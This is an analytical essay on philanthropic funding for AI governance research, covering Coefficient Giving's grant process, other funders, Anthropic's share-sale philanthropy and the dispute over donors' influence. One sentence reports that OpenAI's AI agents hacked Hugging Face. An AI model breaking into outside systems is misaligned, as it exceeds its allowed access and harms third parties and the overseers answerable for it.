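Coefficient Giving expected many strong applicants to hold very different views from its staff, but said that familiarity with its perspective would probably improve their chances. Applicants sceptical of its views could therefore apply, but would probably do better to explain their projects in terms of catastrophic risk.

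### Audience, institution and criteria

Coefficient Giving preferred research planned for a specific audience, perhaps with a place to publish it already in mind. It also preferred applicants who worked at or closely with an established institution, such as a think tank or academic lab, that could help them plan the work and get it read. People without a record of good research could still apply, especially if the project had a clear scope and named advisers.

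These preferences make practical sense, since a report on export controls is more likely to affect a decision if its author knows which officials will read it and has colleagues who can arrange a meeting. But the preferences also make it harder for an outsider to raise a new question. An independent historian would first have to interest an institute, which has its own priorities, and then the funder. The preferences also disadvantage subjects with no obvious reader yet, like many in Dafoe's cluster on ideal governance.

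In the first round, Coefficient Giving focused mainly on the theory of change, the applicant's record and the applicant's strategic judgement, including the ability to make good decisions under uncertainty. Later it also considered costs, scale and how a project might fail or do harm. Applicants had to show that they could tell which risks mattered most, rather than list every conceivable one. This was a reasonable test for a funder that had worried for years about paying for work with harmful results.

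The cost criterion included the time a project would take from other people. For example, a survey of 50 senior officials might require little work from the researcher but take up a lot of the officials' time.

### One project, from idea to grant

Suppose an economist has spent years studying why accountants miss fraud at companies that pay them. The economist wonders whether outside auditors will also be too lenient with the AI companies that hire them, and plans to study audits of every kind of AI system, including hiring software.

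After reading the call, the economist narrows the project to audits of models that might escape human control or help someone make a weapon. Its audience will be the state officials who are writing audit rules, and a think tank will host it. An engineer who has tested AI models agrees to be a named adviser. The budget is $300,000 a year for two years.

The application then goes through three stages. The figures for the first two come from the call, and those for the third come from Coefficient Giving's general description of its grantmaking.

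| Stage | Applicant's time | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short form | Up to 1 hour | Usually 1 week, with a target of 3 at most |
| Full proposal | 2 to 6 hours | A target of 3 weeks at most |
| Investigation | About 20 hours | 1 to 3 months |

The paperwork and conversations take between 23 and 27 hours. If both replies take the full three weeks, the economist waits about two and a half to four and a half months in all. But Coefficient Giving assumed that applicants already had a plan when they opened the form, and working one out could take weeks.

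During the investigation the economist can revise the proposal in discussion with the grant investigator. These discussions are the funder's most direct chance to change the research question, and outsiders can't observe them. An applicant rejected at the first stage has spent only an hour but usually gets no explanation. If the economist were rejected then, they might conclude that Coefficient Giving has no interest in auditors, when the problem was a weak theory of change.

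The final question still comes from the economist's own research, and it may be more useful than the original because particular officials need the answer. But dropping hiring software could weaken the evidence, because many more companies use it than build frontier models, so there may be more audits to compare. The economist could try to keep the hiring software audits as a case study, since Coefficient Giving welcomed comparisons with other fields as long as the project was relevant to catastrophic risk.

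Coefficient Giving typically preferred a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, after which it would consider renewal. It thought other funders should ideally pay for smaller projects, and invited applicants with such projects to apply only after another funder had rejected them. A researcher who needed $25,000 for interviews would have done better to apply to a platform such as Manifund, whose grants averaged roughly $26,000 in 2025.

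### When the funder looks for the gap

Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely but closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps they considered critical. It still expected to increase its governance giving that year and thought it would probably open more calls, but gave no date.

Under the call, a researcher proposed a question within the funder's subjects, and the funder accepted or rejected it. With the newer approach, an investigator decides what nobody is doing well enough, then looks for someone to do it. This can produce work that no applicant would have suggested. For instance, a lawyer with a secure job is unlikely to propose a new institute on AI treaties unless a funder has already shown interest.

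In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that many of its best grants had required staff to recruit a founder or more or less create the organisation themselves. He also warned that funders with a strategy can fall into thinking they know all the answers and treating the people they support almost like subcontractors. A funder that supports any proposal above a certain standard is more open to what applicants know. Berger wanted to combine the two approaches and let each team decide the balance.

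The funder needs good strategic judgement for its staff to choose which gaps to fill. Yet three of its longest-serving AI strategy researchers, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025. Berger thought outside groups could do such research well, but that it was hard to turn a theoretical paper into a plan for grants. Rebuilding an internal research team was only a "potential priority" for 2026.

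Funder-initiated work can still leave researchers a lot of freedom. Open Philanthropy helped create CSET in 2019 and let the centre's staff choose most of their research questions. The danger Berger described is greater if the funder chooses both the organisation and its subject, and hopes for a particular answer.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), which began in September, is a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Like the governance call, it is open to outsiders, but it is based on the premise that critical problems need someone to take responsibility for them and no one has. Coefficient Giving especially hopes to attract people who now work at frontier AI companies.

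Ordinary calls for proposals continued in other subjects. The call on AI and global health accepted applications until 21 August 2026 and offered $10 million to $30 million in total, according to Arizona State University. Its suggested topics included how poorer countries could adapt if AI disrupts their labour markets, and whether health funders should change how they compare the cost-effectiveness of projects. Economists and public health researchers could therefore still propose questions about governing AI, though in a narrower area.

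### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

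Coefficient Giving doesn't give a separate total for governance research. Its security and field-building categories can include some, such as a fellowship for future policy analysts, but the amount isn't known, so funding for a subject like AI law may not have grown sixfold since 2024.

Technical research accounts for much of the growth up to 2025. Coefficient Giving said in the CEO's letter that its giving for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly because of a detailed call for proposals. If both documents count grants in the same way, technical work received $111 million of the $183 million increase, or 61%. Other giving rose from $122 million to $194 million, which is fast growth but much slower than for technical work.

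In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later. By September, Coefficient Giving expected it to almost triple.

### Faster approvals and shorter timelines

Coefficient Giving said it was hurrying mainly because it thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years and because it expected new donors to enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it reasoned that money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

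To move faster, it shortened its investigations and removed some steps. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, staff took 12 days from their first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. The economist in the example above could have waited longer for replies to the first two forms.

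Making grant decisions quickly reduces the chance that a good researcher takes another job while waiting, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Grants have also become larger. Of the grants of over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for catastrophic risks, most were made in 2026. It regards staff time as its main constraint, which gives it a reason to prefer a few large grants to many small ones, since a $20 million grant is unlikely to take 100 times as much work as a $200,000 one.

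Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI in the next few years, while other teams prepare for a wider range of dates. Shorter timelines affect which questions seem worth studying. Guest's 2023 report estimated that a treaty on training AI models would take about four years to negotiate. Research on what officials could do without a treaty is therefore more urgent if transformative AI is three years away, while the treaty may be a better subject if it is 15 years away. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worthwhile in either case, though this is more plausible for training programmes than for a study written for next year's legislature.

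A large renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress, is consistent with both possibilities. The grant is $68 million over three years. That is about $23 million a year, nearly twice GovAI's total spending in 2025. The full grant is also more than double what Coefficient Giving had given Epoch in total over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and starting programmes on the economics of AI.

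Many of Epoch's subjects, such as how AI capabilities improve and how much computing power exists, are close to Dafoe's technical landscape cluster. People who disagree about policy can use the same data, including an official considering a legal threshold and a critic who thinks thresholds are pointless.

### The other funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest of several funders of AI safety work, and most of them include some governance work in that category. The sums in the table are approximate. "Est." marks an estimate based on incomplete public information, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another's projects.

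| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million (est.) |
| OpenAI Foundation | None for AI safety | $250 million (est.) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million (est.) | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million (est.) |

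The estimates can be quite rough. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If its giving continues at the same rate, the total for the year will be

2 × (266 − 89) = $354 million.

But a few large gifts could account for most of the increase, and the second half of the year may be quieter. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 for all purposes, and the estimate for it is a guess at how much of that will go to AI safety.

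Coefficient Giving's share of the funding in the table falls from about 72% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, assuming a total of $1 billion for Coefficient Giving and the midpoint of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's range. Institutes may therefore have a better chance of finding a second large donor, though Coefficient Giving still provides more than the other five funders combined. The table leaves out funders of research on present harms, such as the Humanity AI coalition.

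Each funder supports research on different questions. Longview's recommendations depend partly on the interests of the donors it advises. It also manages two funds, one for work on frontier AI and one for work on digital minds, meaning AI systems that could have experiences that matter morally.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists AI resilience as one of its three priority programmes and describes it as support for practical technical solutions. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Engineering work to protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks would probably fit, but political science research on treaties probably wouldn't.

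The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whom Dafoe thanked in 2018. Tallinn's priorities are unusually specific about policy and include speed limits on AI development, certificates for data centres, liability laws and ways to switch AI systems off. The fund may suit a researcher who wants to know how an off-switch would work, but one who doubts that governments should build it might have a better chance with Coefficient Giving, whose list of priorities is broader.

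Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, is interested in preventing AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems. Few governments have asked for advice on the last two, so an institute that follows legislative timetables would be unlikely to choose them. Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. Its $10 million programme in 2025 supported 27 projects on the basic science of AI safety.

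### Gifts from AI company wealth

These sums are small compared with what employees and founders of AI companies might give. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year across all causes.

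A listing lets people sell shares that were previously hard to turn into cash. Anthropic listed first, and announced on 20 November 2026 that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways money could reach charities. The values below use the $83 price and rely partly on estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

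| Source | Value at $83 a share | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | No timetable for giving it away |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | About $66 billion | Most employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | Restrictions on sales for up to a year, and the founders can change their minds |

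The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggested that the fund might make large donations to charities or distribute money directly to particular groups of people, and gave the effects of AI on jobs as an example of a problem it could address. Anthropic also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. An institute could presumably ask the fund to pay for a study of unemployment insurance, but not for a campaign to pass a bill based on the study.

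Employees have more say over their own gifts. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, and the company matches each share they pledge with up to three more. But many will probably use donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay charities a minimum amount each year. An employee could give shares to such a fund in 2027 and wait ten years before directing the money to an AI governance institute, or never direct it to one.

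The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge in late October at the latest private share price. Less than a month later, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. The value can also fall quickly. TechCrunch put the fund and the employee programme together at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95, and Canelakes calculated that this had fallen to $144 billion two trading days later.

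OpenAI will list its shares later than many donors expected. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). By 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it had also lowered the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. The OpenAI Foundation has already begun making grants, so the delay doesn't stop its giving, but large blocks of unlisted shares are harder to sell.

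Nobody knows how much of this money will pay for research on AI governance. Even 1% of the $144 billion, spread over ten years, would be $144 million a year, or about 12 times what GovAI spent in 2025. But donors may prefer global health or animal welfare. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports the historian Benjamin Soskis's view that AI wealth may inspire more urgent giving than earlier fortunes did, but that few technology executives have managed to give most of their money away.

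Institutes that expand in expectation of these gifts also risk a shortfall if AI companies' share prices drop. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, discusses the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apart from any conflict of interest, Stan argues, the money for such independent scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the AI companies it examines.

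In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of two existing donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, also depends on AI, and asks how likely it is that leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. This is weak evidence, but even a 10% risk matters to an institute about to double its staff.

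Imagine an institute that spends $12 million a year and gets 80% of it from donors whose wealth depends on AI. If their wealth fell by 80% and they cut their gifts in proportion, the institute would have

0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 12 × 0.2 = $4.3 million

a year, about a third of its former budget. Grants that donors had already paid would soften the fall for a year or two.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because the money would be less useful if AI had stalled. That is plausible for research on controlling machines far more capable than people, but less convincing for research on auditing the models that hospitals and governments already use, since they would probably keep using them after a crash.

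## The dispute over funders' influence, 2023 to 2026

When Congress began to consider laws on AI in 2023, journalists started asking who paid the people advising it. Critics of philanthropic funders have since made four charges, often in the same article:

- Donors choose the research questions.
- Researchers keep quiet about things that donors might dislike.
- A few funders have made the field uniform.
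- Donors gain financially if governments accept the conclusions.

The charge that a donor has a financial stake in AI companies and the charge that it controls what researchers study need different evidence, because either could be true without the other.

### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had one of the fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come directly from OpenAI.

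Politico described a network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared that Congress would neglect "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Lazzaro (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, called the influence covert. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The description "covert" is only partly fair, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, though a visitor to a senator's office would have no particular reason to look up who paid the aide.

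The fear about neglected rules is easier to test. That April, Muehlhauser had proposed mandatory safety tests and clearer liability for AI developers, both of which would restrict technology companies. But neither was aimed at biased hiring software or wrongly refused benefits. Critics who wanted Congress to deal with present harms first therefore had a real disagreement with the funder about priorities, even if the funder was not protecting the companies.

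### Gifts to RAND

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large American research organisation, had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. But more than half of RAND's money comes from the federal government, according to *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an attack on AI safety organisations by Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship.

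Open Philanthropy's records fit the sum that Politico gave, but the dates complicate the story. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 and mentions another in April. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the larger gift can hardly have paid for much of the drafting, although RAND may have expected the money. The April gift could have helped fund the work.

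RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the $10.5 million as he wished. He divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new China research centre, and a fund for research on technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* gives the same details on the donor's website. Open Philanthropy later made discretionary gifts of $5 million, $2.5 million and $6 million, for a total of $24 million across the four gifts.

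As with the think tank CSET in 2019, Open Philanthropy let the recipient set the research questions but chose the person who would decide them. Both times it chose Matheny, CSET's first director. Open Philanthropy explained in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* that Matheny's past work, including at CSET, had impressed it. The explanation doesn't mention that Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of CSET's money.

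The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* puts that money at $97 million from 2019 to 2021, slightly less than the $102 million in Open Philanthropy's own announcements. The article also examines Ben Buchanan, a CSET researcher who went to work for the government. Georgetown University continued to pay his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost.

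Politico also reported in December that leaders of the House Science Committee had warned a federal science agency about an AI grant to RAND, one of Open Philanthropy's main recipients. In October it had reported that a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy worked at the same committee. The fellow's presence did not stop the committee's leaders from criticising RAND.

### The First Monday study

In 2024 the journal First Monday published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical study by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices sustain what they called the "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

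In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast episode, Ahmed said the team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund. This was the philanthropy of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The researchers then analysed four places where the community develops and spreads its ideas:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers on AI safety
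- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice from a related charity, join an AI company and spend evenings reading safety papers on a forum. The researchers also argue that members will continue to influence debates about AI around the world because they now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

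The funding also attracted outsiders. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester, treating the money as just another grant and not asking what ideological project lay behind it.

The study usefully describes how a community recruits people and gives them a common vocabulary. But by design it mostly leaves out other communities, so it can't show whether safety researchers are more insular than, say, economists or AI ethics researchers. It also can't show what the same people would have studied without the grants.

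The collapse of FTX partly tested whether one donor's money had held the community together. If it had, the community should have shrunk when the fund closed. Ahmed had prepared for that possibility but found in 2024 that the community was bigger than ever. Members' convictions evidently outlasted this donor, though other donors with similar views were still giving.

The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. Burrell told Hendrix that the label "AI ethics community" might suit their own circle. The contributors reviewed one another's papers, which the editors called a supportive process. They adopted it because reviewers elsewhere had told some authors, in effect, not to name power. Reviewers who share a paper's standpoint may understand it better, but they are less likely to challenge its premises.

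Frazier (2024) replied within weeks in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, arguing that the community includes people from many countries, disciplines and professions, among them AI developers who could lose money under strict regulation. In Frazier's view, this makes the community harder to dismiss as insular. But people from different professions can still have read the same books and depend on the same donors. Frazier was also a Tarbell Fellow that year, on a programme that supports journalism about AI and was itself later criticised.

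### The accusations of 2026

By September 2026 the criticism was aimed at Anthropic as much as at any foundation. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, that allies of the company were behind groups warning about AI. The headline, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, put "independent" in quotation marks.

"Allies" can mean investors, former employees or people who merely agree with the company. For investors, the charge has a clear factual basis. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. All three also fund AI safety work. Their investments establish a financial interest, but do not show that anyone they fund takes instructions from Anthropic.

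The leaders of three safety groups have attacked Anthropic directly, whatever influence its allies hoped to buy. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced on 18 November that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of using its safety reputation to court investors. MIRI president Nate Soares and Future of Life Institute chair Max Tegmark also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

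A week after the Examiner's article, Byline Times, a British investigative outlet, made a similar charge against the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel of 40 experts first met in March 2026 and is meant to give governments a shared body of evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that such panels lose authority if governments doubt their independence.

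Nafeez Ahmed (2026) writes in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, which makes the ties hard to dismiss. Such conflicts are a reason to examine the panel's conclusions, but don't prove them wrong.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had already objected that the definition of AI in the panel's preliminary report, published in July, distracts attention from the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio attributed the definition to an apparent wish to seem neutral, and traced its wording through earlier definitions by the OECD and in the EU's AI Act. Although the definition might suit AI companies, the panel could therefore have arrived at it without any ties to donors.

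### Do donors choose the questions?

Funders plainly influence which broad subjects researchers study. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals excluded work with no major bearing on catastrophic risk, and Humanity AI's call excluded research without community leadership. Influence on particular questions is harder to show. For example, the acknowledgements in Dafoe's 2018 agenda show that funders' staff commented on it, but not what their comments changed.

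Funders reply that they leave recipients free and even pay people to disagree with them. In 2023, the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* awarded $225,000 across six entries for considerations that could influence the funder's views on AI risk and on when advanced AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy asked other researchers not to "overanchor" on the winning essays as a guide to the best topics to explore. The warning was sensible, and it suggests the funder knew its prizes could steer people who hadn't entered.

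In late 2024 Muehlhauser answered several criticisms from within effective altruism. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that "many important risk-reducing activities are impossible for us to do". He added that his team spent almost no time advocating specific policies and mainly funded people who developed and debated their own. The team also recommended projects to other donors, who usually declined.

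Muehlhauser gave one example of a limit set by the donor. Good Ventures had indicated that it didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He said that the boundary was fuzzy, that other donors had money for such work, and that good opportunities were scarcer than funding. Some critics doubted this, arguing that other donors rejected most referrals, which gave organisations planning to work with the political right a strong reason to change their plans.

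A senior grantmaker confirmed that a donor's preferences affected funding decisions, which is some of the best evidence in the dispute. This evidence concerns advocacy more than research, though a think tank that does both would have to consider its donor when planning either.

Funders also argue that nobody else would pay for the questions they support. Muehlhauser hoped that several donors as large as Good Ventures would eventually enter the field. But if funders are right that nobody else would pay, they concede much of the charge about their influence. A donor who pays for a question that would otherwise have gone unstudied has changed the agenda, and regards doing so as the point of the grant. The two sides still disagree about whether the question was worth asking and whether a few wealthy people should have so much say in what gets studied.

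The cost of research can also influence an agenda. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder with $300,000 might therefore choose between 300 computational papers and one study of people. The paper also found that past grant programmes had mainly targeted technical safety, but its examples are programmes from OpenAI and the British government, so the pattern isn't limited to foundations.

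### Do researchers keep quiet?

Self-censorship leaves no public record, so both sides argue from examples. Muehlhauser wrote that "it's fine and normal for grantees to disagree with us", and that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected some of its basic premises. He considered frontier AI companies' precautions inadequate and thought Open Philanthropy's grantees criticised the companies too rarely. Organisations funded on Open Philanthropy's advice regularly proposed policies that nearly all these companies seemed to oppose.

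A critic replied with a best guess that grantees could safely criticise Open Philanthropy's staff but perhaps not Good Ventures or Moskovitz. In the discussion titled *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter relayed the campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many institutions in effective altruism wouldn't fund public campaigns to pause AI for fear of losing influence with AI companies. If that is true, self-censorship began with the funders rather than the researchers.

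The timing of the Center for AI Safety's attack on Anthropic weakens it as evidence that recipients can speak freely. Open Philanthropy had by then given the centre an "exit grant" of about $1.9 million, meant to cover roughly a year of operations. An organisation that no longer expects a renewal has less to lose by speaking out than one whose renewal is due the following month.

Unexplained rejections may also make researchers too cautious. Muehlhauser said that most guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy declined a project were wrong. A researcher who wrongly blames a rejection on a critical blog post they wrote may avoid writing more criticism.

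A survey could measure the problem without exposing anyone. Researchers might divide 400 recipients of grants into two random groups and ask how many statements on a list are true of them, without asking which. One group's list has four harmless statements. The other's has the same four plus "I have dropped a question because a funder might dislike it". If the averages, in an invented example, were 1.6 and 1.9, about

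1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3, or 30%

of the recipients would have dropped a question for that reason. With groups of this size the estimate would be rough, but it would be better than an exchange of anecdotes.

### Have a few funders made the field uniform?

Careers and boards in the field overlap a good deal. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that had called for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. A board member of one member organisation, METR, had been a founding adviser to another, Transluce. The chief executive of a third, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI, worked at CSET and run Longview Philanthropy's AI programme. In Bak-Coleman's view, the wider network had grown with money from effective altruism, with a few exceptions such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

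These overlaps are real, but they would be common in any small field with few experienced people. They matter more if organisations that check one another's work also share donors, because each then has a reason to soften its criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (the technical problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals), found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was very small, and the study didn't examine who had funded the papers.

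Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who feared catastrophe built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding some of academia's faults but perhaps losing some of its strengths. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers cluster strongly within their own fields, with fragile links between the two. It also attributes much of the safety field's direction to effective altruism. But ethics researchers cluster too, so concentrated funding for safety can't fully explain the clustering.

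Funders point, with good evidence, to disagreements among the people they support. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. Many believed the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but more people opposed such standard views than the author had expected. Muehlhauser had earlier reported "very little consensus" about which policies would help.

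Researchers can reach different conclusions while studying the same subjects. Two may disagree about whether a treaty would make human extinction less likely, for example, while both neglect the effects of automated welfare decisions. Evidence of disagreement therefore refutes the claim that donors have bought a single conclusion, but it does not show whether they have narrowed the range of subjects. Testing that would require comparing the subjects of funded and unfunded research.

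### Do donors profit from the conclusions?

Several large donors own or have owned shares in AI companies, and some future donors will be those companies' founders and employees. The research's effect on their wealth is less clear. Strict safety rules might cost a company money, or might hurt its smaller competitors more. Warnings that AI could overpower humanity might frighten investors, or convince them that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

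An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that a donor holds $1 billion of shares in a leading AI company, and that a proposed rule would cut the whole industry's value by 5% but win the company business worth 8% of its own value. The donor gains

$1 billion × (0.08 − 0.05) = $30 million.

If the rule won the company business worth only 2%, the donor would lose $30 million. An outsider who knew that the donor held shares, but not how the rule would affect competition, couldn't tell which result the donor should want.

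A donor who has given the shares to a foundation can't personally spend any gain in their value, but the foundation will have more to give away, so its managers still have an interest in the share price. The charge would be stronger if organisations funded by Anthropic's investors consistently supported rules that favoured Anthropic, while similar organisations without such donors opposed them. Nobody in the dispute has published that comparison.

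### What studies of sponsorship have found

Researchers know much more about sponsorship by industry. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai, Grundy and Bero, 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and found that industry tends to favour products and activities that can make money. The other 17 analysed companies' internal documents and described strategies for reshaping whole fields by supporting topics that helped the companies' legal and policy positions.

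Funders can have this kind of influence even if every study is honest. For example, a food company that pays for many studies of exercise and few of sugar can change what the public knows about obesity.

In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. They found that AI companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Philanthropically funded groups could study these problems, but those that concentrate on catastrophic risk may neglect many of them too.

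The findings about industry apply only partly to foundations. A foundation usually has no product to sell and no lawsuit to defend, so it lacks the motives that explain many of the cases in the review. It can still change a field by choosing which subjects to fund, whatever its motive. In 2008 the World Health Organization's malaria chief, Arata Kochi, complained that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research risked stifling diverse views among scientists. This was one official's opinion, and his organisation's own authority was at stake, but the foundation he criticised had no obvious profit to make. Foundations whose wealth consists largely of AI shares resemble industry sponsors more closely.

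In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) examined how scientists respond when a public funder, the US National Institutes of Health, offers money for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic. If AI governance researchers are similar, a modest grant will seldom turn a critic of surveillance into a specialist on engineered pathogens, and donors will mostly support people who were already interested in the topics they fund. Researchers in a young field may be easier to move, especially students who haven't yet specialised.

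### What organisations disclose

GovAI names its main funders but not the size of their gifts, so readers can see who might influence it. The AI Now Institute says that funders don't dictate its research areas, which is a promise about how it handles such influence.

Neither is enough for a reader to judge how much an organisation depends on one donor. Donors' announcements can help. Humanity AI's, for example, gives the size of its grant to AI Now. Open Philanthropy's records of its gifts to RAND include the amount and purpose of each gift and the employee who recommended it. But each of these sources covers only one donor, and a private donor may publish nothing.

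A promise of independence is also hard to check. An institute could make its promise more credible by publishing each large donor's share of its budget, any restrictions on the money, and whether the donor saw drafts. It could also disclose whether the donor holds shares in companies the research concerns, and which of the institute's managers used to work for the donor. The last disclosure would have helped readers of CSET's early work, since CSET's director of strategy came from Open Philanthropy.

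### Telling steering from selection

Most of the evidence in this dispute fits two explanations. Donors may have changed what researchers study, or they may have found people who already agreed with them. Open Philanthropy's hiring of Muehlhauser and Dewey suggests that shared beliefs often came before the money. Choosing people who already agree still affects the field, because they can hire staff and train students, while others may have to leave.

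A researcher could separate the two by recording what people studied several years before they first applied for a grant, then comparing those who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed. The invented figures below show the share of each group's papers that are about catastrophic risk.

| | Before applying | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly funded | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
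| Narrowly rejected | 58% | 68% | +10 points |
| Other AI policy researchers | 15% | 20% | +5 points |

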